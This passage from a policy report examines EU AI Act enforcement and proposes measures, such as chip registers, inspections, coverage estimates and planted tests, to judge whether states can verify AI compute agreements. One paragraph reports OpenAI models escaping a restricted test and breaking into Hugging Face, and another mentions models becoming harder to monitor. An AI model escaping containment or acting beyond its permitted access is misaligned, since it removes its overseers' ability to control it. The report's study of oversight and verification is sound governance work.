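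The counts also differ on which states have finished. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed eight contact points in spring 2026, three of them still awaiting a final national decision. Only five of those eight states were among the tracker's nine. Denmark was missing from the Commission's list, although its law had been in force since the day of the deadline. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, published by the Danish newspaper B.T. in August 2026, reported that Denmark had yet to appoint a national supervisor. The article concerns transparency rules that had just begun to apply, which the 2025 law may not cover.

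At the other extreme, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, says that every state complied. The 2,000 or so authorities probably include a great many existing regulators of products and services that gained some responsibility for AI. The number of states that met the deadline therefore ranges from two to 27, depending on how compliance is defined.

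The only complete row in the table covers the easiest duty. States only had to list existing bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection offices and equality bodies. Hungary listed one and Germany listed 20, but these counts do not measure how well each country protects rights.

The number of designated authorities has risen since June. Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports that a German law putting the agency in charge took effect on 29 July. If the final law also made the agency the notifying authority, as the draft did, Germany became the tenth state with both kinds of authority. Austria still had neither on 30 July, according to the Grüne (2026), an opposition party, which blamed a year of quarrels over which office should be responsible.

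Pinto gives similar reasons for delays elsewhere. French ministries struggled to divide the work, Luxembourg's parliament was still examining its bill, and early elections slowed Germany. These governments have plenty of lawyers and money, so low priority and bureaucratic rivalry explain the delays better than a lack of capacity.

The Commission can start legal proceedings against a state that hasn't named an AI authority, but it may be slow to do so. In November 2026 it opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over missing or incomplete designations under a separate law on deforestation, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The deadline for those designations had passed nearly three years earlier. At that pace, cases over AI authorities would begin in mid-2028.

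### Powers and staff

On paper, the national authorities can monitor systems remotely, demand a company's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. The Act also requires states to give the authorities adequate money, staff and equipment.

In a June 2025 letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the European Commission asked governments for the names of their authorities, the legal basis of the authorities' powers, their penalty rules, and a report on the authorities' money and staff "with an assessment of their adequacy". A state without a law had to describe its progress and give an expected date of adoption. The Commission did not ask for the number of checks or cases, which was reasonable because most of the authorities did not exist yet. Its questions about resources go further than the OPCW's overview, but each government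 assesses the adequacy of its own staff.

The Council of the EU cites a European Commission estimate that leaving certain AI systems to national authorities would take the equivalent of 117 full-time staff across the Union, or about four per country. The Commission made the estimate while governments were negotiating which of these systems the AI Office, its enforcement arm for the AI Act, should take over. The estimate covers only one part of the work, and it is a forecast of need that does not show how many people any authority has hired.

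The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times report that put the office's safety unit at about 40. These staff have to check the claims of the world's largest AI developers, which employ thousands.

### Investigations so far

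The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 1 September, the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies information requests about safety, security and copyright, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

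In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

These requests are a form of enforcement, and they are better evidence than any number of designations. But a request mainly tests whether a company replies. That month a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure that the requests were followed by evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing use.

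An incident in July 2026 showed how much the Commission depends on companies to come forward. OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Even a well-staffed office might have struggled to bring a case, because the Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release.

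National enforcement is harder to assess. At a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 November, member states compared their experience of market surveillance and the rules on banned practices, so some of them are evidently doing this work. Uuk's summary of the meeting does not include the number of checks, warnings or fines. Trackers cannot supply these figures while they record only appointments. The directory kept by the privacy professionals' association IAPP (Pliauškaitė, in *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory*) sorts authorities into officially designated, awaiting designation and not yet identified.

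### Duties that do not apply yet

Many of the EU AI Act's rules are not yet in force, so nobody can break them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. National authorities will enforce those duties.

| Rules | Apply from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | National authorities |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
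| Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | 2 August 2026, with four more months for some existing systems | National authorities |
| New bans, including on systems that make sexual content without consent | 2 December 2026 | National authorities |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | National authorities |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | National authorities |

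A state with no cases against high-risk hiring software in 2026 has therefore not failed to enforce the law. A lack of cases over banned uses is more informative, but only where an authority exists and has had time to investigate. Six states had no authority in June, and a new office may need a year or more to hire staff and finish its first investigation.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards and difficulty setting up national governance among the problems the amendment addressed. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard under the Act only in October 2026. Postponing obligations is sensible if companies don't yet know what they have to do, but it rewards governments that were slow to appoint a regulator, because that regulator now has less to enforce.

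### Readiness assessments and indices

Outside Europe, the best-known international measures mostly describe policies, institutions and resources. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published a readiness assessment in 2023 to help countries apply its recommendation on AI ethics. A national team answers questions about law, society, the economy, education and infrastructure, and the result is a report with advice for that country rather than a ranking.

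The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to measuring practice. For its first edition, in 2024, researchers in 138 countries looked for evidence in 19 areas and scored government actions separately from adopted frameworks. They concluded that having a framework does not guarantee responsible use of AI. But the actions they counted could be training courses or guidelines as well as investigations.

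Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments by how ready they are to use AI in public services. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of more than a thousand AI policies.

| Measure | What it counts | Main source of information | Closest item to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO readiness assessment | Answers about laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure | National team working with UNESCO | Questions about laws and oversight bodies |
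| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2024 | Frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state groups | Researchers in each country | Government actions |
| Oxford Insights index, 2024 | 40 indicators for 188 governments | Mostly existing datasets | General ratings of the quality of government |
| OECD policy database | Policy initiatives | Mostly governments | Entries for oversight bodies |

The United States ranked first in the 2024 Oxford Insights index, although it had no comprehensive federal AI law to enforce. That result is reasonable for an index of readiness to use AI, since a country can be excellent at using a technology while doing little to regulate it. But it makes the ranking the wrong basis for a donor's choice of which regulators to help.

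The Oxford index also shares a weakness with the 1540 matrices, because a country earns credit for a national AI strategy whether or not its government carries it out.

### What AI capacity-building is for

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building, proposed by China. Two months later, governments agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on technology. Both aim mainly to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in skills, computing power, data and access to AI. Success on those terms means more trained people and more countries able to build or use AI.

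These are worthwhile goals, but a country could reach all of them and still be unable to check a data centre. General training helps, because a country with no AI engineers cannot hire one as an inspector. But the number of graduates is a poor measure of what the regulator can do.

A few programmes address supervision. In 2023 UNESCO and the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure began a project, with European Commission support, to help European authorities prepare to supervise AI. These authorities are in some of the world's richest countries, where regulators can probably find expertise more easily than in most of the countries the UN programmes are meant to help.

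The organisations behind these indices and programmes can fairly say that they never set out to measure enforcement. The OECD's database helps officials see what other governments have tried, and it does not need to count inspections to do that well. The field is also young. By December 2026, the AI Office had held its main powers for four months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for 16 years before its parties agreed on the present criteria for national laws.

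AI governance is new, which helps explain the lack of results but is a weaker justification for the choice of what to count. Under the AI Act, national authorities must report to the Commission every year and tell it about the measures they take and the results of their risk evaluations. Those reports could become a record of enforcement within a few years if the Commission publishes the figures by country.

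## Measures that would show a state can verify AI activity

Naming a regulator is the easiest part of an agreement on AI activity. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways for states to check that others are keeping such an agreement, and these proposals show what the regulator would have to do next. They focus on techniques, such as sensors and inspections, rather than on how to tell whether a particular country's officials can use them. Some measures of that ability have to come from other treaties.

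### What an AI authority would have to do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to break rules on large-scale AI. A company could describe a training run falsely, describe it truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule, run something undeclared on declared chips, or keep a whole cluster of chips secret. A cheat needs only one of these to work, so the chance of catching a deliberate violation is roughly the chance of catching it where the checks are weakest.

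*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns such checks into duties with deadlines. The draft treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power), move the chips to declared sites and hand over a register of them. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. If it discovered a forbidden run, it would have to halt and report it. No government has agreed to anything like this, but the draft shows what the work would involve.

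| Task | What an authority could use now | What is still missing | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find large computing sites | Satellite images, building permits, grid connections, chip sales records | Reliable ways to find small or hidden sites | Host state, with outsiders looking for sites that a government hides |
| Check declared chips and power use | Physical counts, serial numbers, electricity meters | Known error rates for power readings | Host state, with international spot checks |
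| Establish who uses the chips and for what | Billing records and identity checks on customers | Proof of what the chips computed that a dishonest operator cannot fake | Host state for identities, international specialists for the computing |
| Gain access | Ordinary inspection powers and warrants | Agreed ways to protect secrets | Host state, which would also admit international inspectors |
| Report and correct breaches | Orders, fines, cutting off the power | Agreed rules on what to report | Host state, with an international body confirming the result |

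Some of these techniques are ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring and physical inspections as usable today, and chip registries and identity checks as close to it. Chips that securely count their own operations would need 18 months to four years of development, and about four more years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods need years of research.

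The hardest task is finding out what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from readings such as power use and network traffic, at least when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise one kind of work as another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that inspectors can later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the record. The method does not cover undeclared sites.

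In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their standard is demanding because they assume that the checks must work even for military and intelligence services. A national authority usually has an easier task, because it checks companies and can question their staff, demand their records and call the police if they refuse. A customer list that would never convince a rival government may be good enough for a regulator that can fine the cloud company if the list is false.

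An international inspectorate would still have to do some of the verification, because no national authority is likely to expose a secret project run by its own government. It would also make sense for several small countries to share a specialist who can repeat part of a training run, since each may need one only once every few years. Harack and colleagues distinguish between outsiders who inspect sites directly and outsiders who check the national regulator. They expect states to prefer direct inspection when checking others, because it is more reliable, and checks on the regulator when others check them.

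Baker and colleagues expect a host government to notice a violation on its territory sooner than foreign inspectors would, so its failure to report one could be a sign of complicity. But this conclusion is fair only if the government was able to notice the violation. Without some measure of that ability, other states can't tell whether a government hid a violation or missed it.

### How large a forbidden run is

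How good the authority has to be depends on the limit in the agreement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week, or roughly 2,700 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 270,000 chip-hours. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several proposals and finds that two would set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which takes a thousand times as many chip-hours.

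| Size of site | Power | Visible signs, if nobody is hiding it | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Fits in a shipping container, with ordinary air conditioning | 16 weeks | About 300 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 11 days | 31 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers that are unusual on such a small building | 27 hours | 3 years |
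| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Hard to conceal | Under 3 hours | 16 weeks |

The times assume that sites of every size are equally efficient. The signs come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites above about 10 megawatts. This threshold depends on one study, in which a program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts from satellite images and missed all four below it.

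If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, an authority could concentrate on a few giant sites that foreign governments can probably see too. If it were 10²⁴, a site with 1,000 chips could break the rule in 11 days, and satellites would probably not detect it. An annual inspection would almost certainly miss the run, so the authority would need continuous records as well as visits. Those records would have to be very complete, because the 270,000 chip-hours needed for the run are less than 4% of the monthly capacity of a site with 10,000 chips. An authority that could account for 95% of that capacity could not rule out a forbidden run.

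A company could also spread one run over several small sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings. Verification is likely to get harder. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to produce an equally capable model, so an agreement may have to lower its limit. An authority that was good at finding sites with 10,000 chips would then have to show that it could find much smaller ones.

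### Seven measures

The last column of the table separates what researchers have proposed for AI from what would be borrowed from other fields.

| Measure | What it records | Evidence and who collects it | How someone could distort it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of relevant sites and chips on the authority's register | An outside team's survey, compared with the register | Showing the team the register, or splitting sites to stay below the size limit | Task proposed for AI; measure inferred from chemical industry surveys |
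| Declaration error | Share of sampled chips that do not match the register, and of chip-hours with no declared user | Counts, meters and billing records, collected by the authority and rechecked by outsiders | Moving chips before a count, or inventing customers | Checks proposed for AI; error rate inferred from chemical declarations |
| Inspections per declared site | Visits the authority started itself, divided by the number of sites | Dated reports from the authority | Making many short visits to easy sites | Inferred from chemical inspections |
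| Time to access | Hours from the decision to inspect until inspectors see the chips and records | Orders and entry logs, checked by an auditor | Warning the site before the clock starts | Partly proposed for AI |
| Share of findings corrected | Breaches that a follow-up check confirms as fixed on time | The authority's files, with outside spot checks | Recording only breaches that are easy to fix | Duty to halt breaches proposed for AI; measure inferred from aviation audits |
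| Detection rate in planted tests | Share of planted violations found | A sealed list kept by a national auditor or the treaty body | Tipping off inspectors, or planting only easy cases | Attacks on techniques proposed for AI; tests of authorities inferred from laboratory tests |
| Performance without donor staff | The other results after foreign advisers leave | The treaty body repeats the measures | Keeping the advisers under another title | Inferred from development aid |

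To find declaration errors, inspectors should sample both the register and the chips in the building. Looking for the chips that match sampled serial numbers reveals any that have gone missing, and looking up sampled chips in the register reveals any that nobody declared. Suppose inspectors look for 300 of a site's 10,000 registered chips and cannot find nine of them. If the same 3% were missing across the whole site, that would be about 300 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks.

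The electricity meter gives a rough second check. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so if the site used 14, inspectors would want to know what was using the other four. It might be ordinary servers or newer chips that use more power. Ansari notes that no published study shows how often power readings raise false alarms about training, so an authority should use them to decide where to look, not as proof of a violation.

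Billing records show who paid for the chips, though the customer may have rented them for somebody else. A customer can also split its work among several cloud companies or countries, as Ansari points out, and then no single authority sees the whole run.

Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours. This measures how remote a site is, but a company can still keep inspectors waiting at the gate. The measured time should therefore include any wait until inspectors can see both the chips and the records. The authority should also publish the longest access times along with the typical one, because companies with something to hide have the most reason to delay.

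*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for exercises that explore how a cheating state might get round the checks, and Baker and colleagues want experts to attack the proposed devices before states rely on them. Both kinds of test would reveal flaws in the techniques. To test the officials, the organisers could plant a false chip count, a customer with an invented identity, or a small training run that a cooperating company has labelled as customer service. The training run would need only 16 chips for a few days, which is too small to require approval even under Scher and colleagues' draft.

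Donor staff matter more in AI than in most fields because few governments can match industry pay for engineers. If foreign advisers carried out 12 of an authority's 14 inspections, the record mainly shows that the advisers can inspect. Repeating the measures a year after the advisers leave would show how much capacity remains, and a sharp fall would suggest the kind of imitation that Pritchett and colleagues describe in aid projects. A small office may also depend on one engineer who could leave for industry, so it would be worth running a planted test while that person is on holiday.

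Averaging the seven measures into one score would be a mistake. Suppose an authority detects 90% of violations at registered sites but has only 50% of the country's sites on its register. If companies break the rules by accident, and equally often at both kinds of site, the authority will catch about 45% of violations. But a company that intends to break the rules will use an unregistered site, where the authority catches almost nothing. Averaging 90% and 50% gives 70%, which overstates the detection rate in both cases.

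### Estimating coverage

Coverage is the hardest of the seven to measure, because nobody has a complete list of sites to compare with the register. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. An authority's register can serve as the first catch and an independent survey as the second.

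Suppose an authority lists 20 large computing sites. A university team that has not seen the list searches satellite images, building permits and grid connections, and finds 15 sites, 12 of which are on the authority's list. The authority therefore knows about 12 of the 15 sites that somebody else found, or 80%. If it knows about the same share of all sites, its 20 are 80% of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

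The two lists together contain 23 different sites, so the estimate implies that about two more are on neither.

Because the sample has only fifteen sites, the 95% interval for coverage is wide, from about 52% to 96%. At the lower end, the country would have about 38 sites. Coverage cannot exceed 87%, however, because the survey found three sites that the authority had missed, so the authority had identified at most 20 of the 23 known sites.

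The estimate also assumes that the lists are independent, so that a site on one is no more likely than any other site to be on the other. This is unlikely for data centres. Almost anyone can find a giant one with its own substation, while a small one in an old warehouse is hard for everybody to find. The same totals could come from this mixture:

| | Authority's list | Survey | On both | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
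|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Small sites | 10 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 40% |
| All sites | 20 | 15 | 12 | 35 | 57% |

Separating the sites by size raises the estimated total from 25 to 35 and cuts coverage from 80% to 57%, although the number of known sites hasn't changed. The separate estimates are less biased but less precise. The figure for small sites is based on only five sites, and its interval runs from about 5% to 85%.

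Sites hidden from both lists are a worse problem. If the country also had 15 clusters in basements, with false paperwork and no visible cooling, neither the authority nor the university could find them. The counts would stay at 20, 15 and 12, so the simple estimate would still be 25. But the true total would be 40 and the true coverage 50%, which is outside the interval. A bigger survey with the same methods would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

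A list from a different kind of source, such as chip makers' sales records, customs data or reports from employees, would help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI showing that a public survey of the largest data centres located 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, while tracing ownership linked 15.7 million (78%) to a company. If customs records show that 60,000 chips entered a country and its authority can find only 45,000, the authority has good reason to keep looking, even if every known building is on its register. Smuggled chips would be missing from the customs data as well, but anyone hiding a site would then have to keep it out of several kinds of record at once.

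The survey can also be wrong. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses public records to screen for data centres that probably do AI work, but the method cannot confirm which of them do. If the survey's three extra sites were ordinary data centres, the authority would have all 12 real AI data centres, and its estimated coverage would rise from 80% to 100%. Someone should visit those three sites before anyone publishes the figure.

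### Two invented states

Two hypothetical countries, Arden and Belmark, each have about 25 large computing sites. Arden has copied a complete model law, with registration, inspection powers and heavy fines. Belmark has only a three-page order, issued under its electricity act, that requires sites above a certain size to register and admit officials.

| | Arden | Belmark |
|---|---|---|
| Required legal provisions in place | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
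| Sites on the register | 8 | 20 |
| Sites in an outside survey that are also on the register | 5 of 15 (33%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Inspections last year | 0 | 14, of which 13 by its own staff |
| Sampled chips that do not match the register | Never checked | 3% |
| Typical time to access | Never tried | 2 days |
| Breaches corrected | None found | 9 of 11 |
| Planted violations found | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

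A report that counted laws would list Arden as complete and Belmark as partial, just as the OPCW lists the Comoros as complete and Iceland as partial. Belmark does better in all the other rows. Ten planted violations are a small sample, but if the two authorities were equally good, Belmark would get a lead this large by chance only about 1% of the time.

Belmark's thin law causes problems. It has no fines, so a company that refuses to fix two breaches can ignore the authority. It also gives officials no right to ask cloud companies who their customers are, and all three planted violations that officials missed involved customers with invented identities. A legal adviser could help Belmark more than another technical course, and might do so within months.

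Arden is harder to help, because the table does not show whether its office lacks engineers, its government never intended to inspect anyone, or its law is too new to have had an effect. Real states will seldom be this easy to compare, but FATF's ratings of Austria show a similar contrast between rules and practice.

### Objections and possible answers

Many countries have no large computing sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. A government with no large sites has nothing to inspect, but it could invite an outside survey to confirm that there are none and require its electricity companies to report any request for a very large connection. A tester could submit a false request and check whether the authority hears about it. Chips may also pass through such a country, so its customs officers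 may need testing more than its AI officials do.

Companies will worry that inspectors could leak a model or a list of customers. The risk is greatest where the authority is weak, because spies can more easily bribe badly paid officials and break into poorly protected computers. But most of the measures do not require such sensitive information. Baker and colleagues point out that information about who owns chips is less sensitive than information about what the chips compute, and an authority can work out its coverage, chip counts and access times without seeing any code. When inspectors have to see sensitive data, they could read it on site and take nothing away, as Scher and colleagues propose.

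Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. In a 2025 report, Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre, guarded by both sides, where software would examine a company's data and release only the verdict. Regulators with little money could use it without building anything themselves. However, they acknowledge that the centre would face security problems for which no robust solution is publicly known.

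Sovereignty is a harder objection, especially for data centres that serve the armed forces. Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines the agency's tools one by one as possible models for AI. But a nuclear reactor is far harder to move or disguise than 1,000 chips, so inspectors would probably ask to enter more ordinary buildings. An agreement could leave military sites to a separate arrangement and let each country's own auditor run the planted tests. The coverage figure should then come with a count of the sites it leaves out. Otherwise a government could improve its score by declaring an awkward data centre to be military.

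The measures need not cost much. In a country with 20 sites, sending three inspectors to each site for three days a year would take 180 working days. The outside survey would add 120 days and the planted tests 40, for a total of 340, or about one and a half full-time jobs. These numbers are guesses, and good engineers are expensive, but a modest registration fee could pay for the work. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a site with 10,000 of them holds over $300 million worth of chips.

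Continuous monitoring would cost much more. Baker and colleagues think precise checks might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. Ansari cites a much cheaper way to check where chips are. A few dozen servers around the world could limit how far away each chip might be by timing its replies, which cannot travel faster than light. The system might cost under $1 million over several years, but it would not show what the chips were computing.

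Publishing the results could help the people the authority is trying to catch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could guide evaders. A table showing that one country finds only 40% of its small sites would be even more useful to them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the methods, so that outsiders can look for flaws, and keeping others secret. A treaty body could similarly publish the average score at once and each country's results perhaps two years later. A weak authority would have time to fix its worst gaps, but its government would know that the figures would be published.
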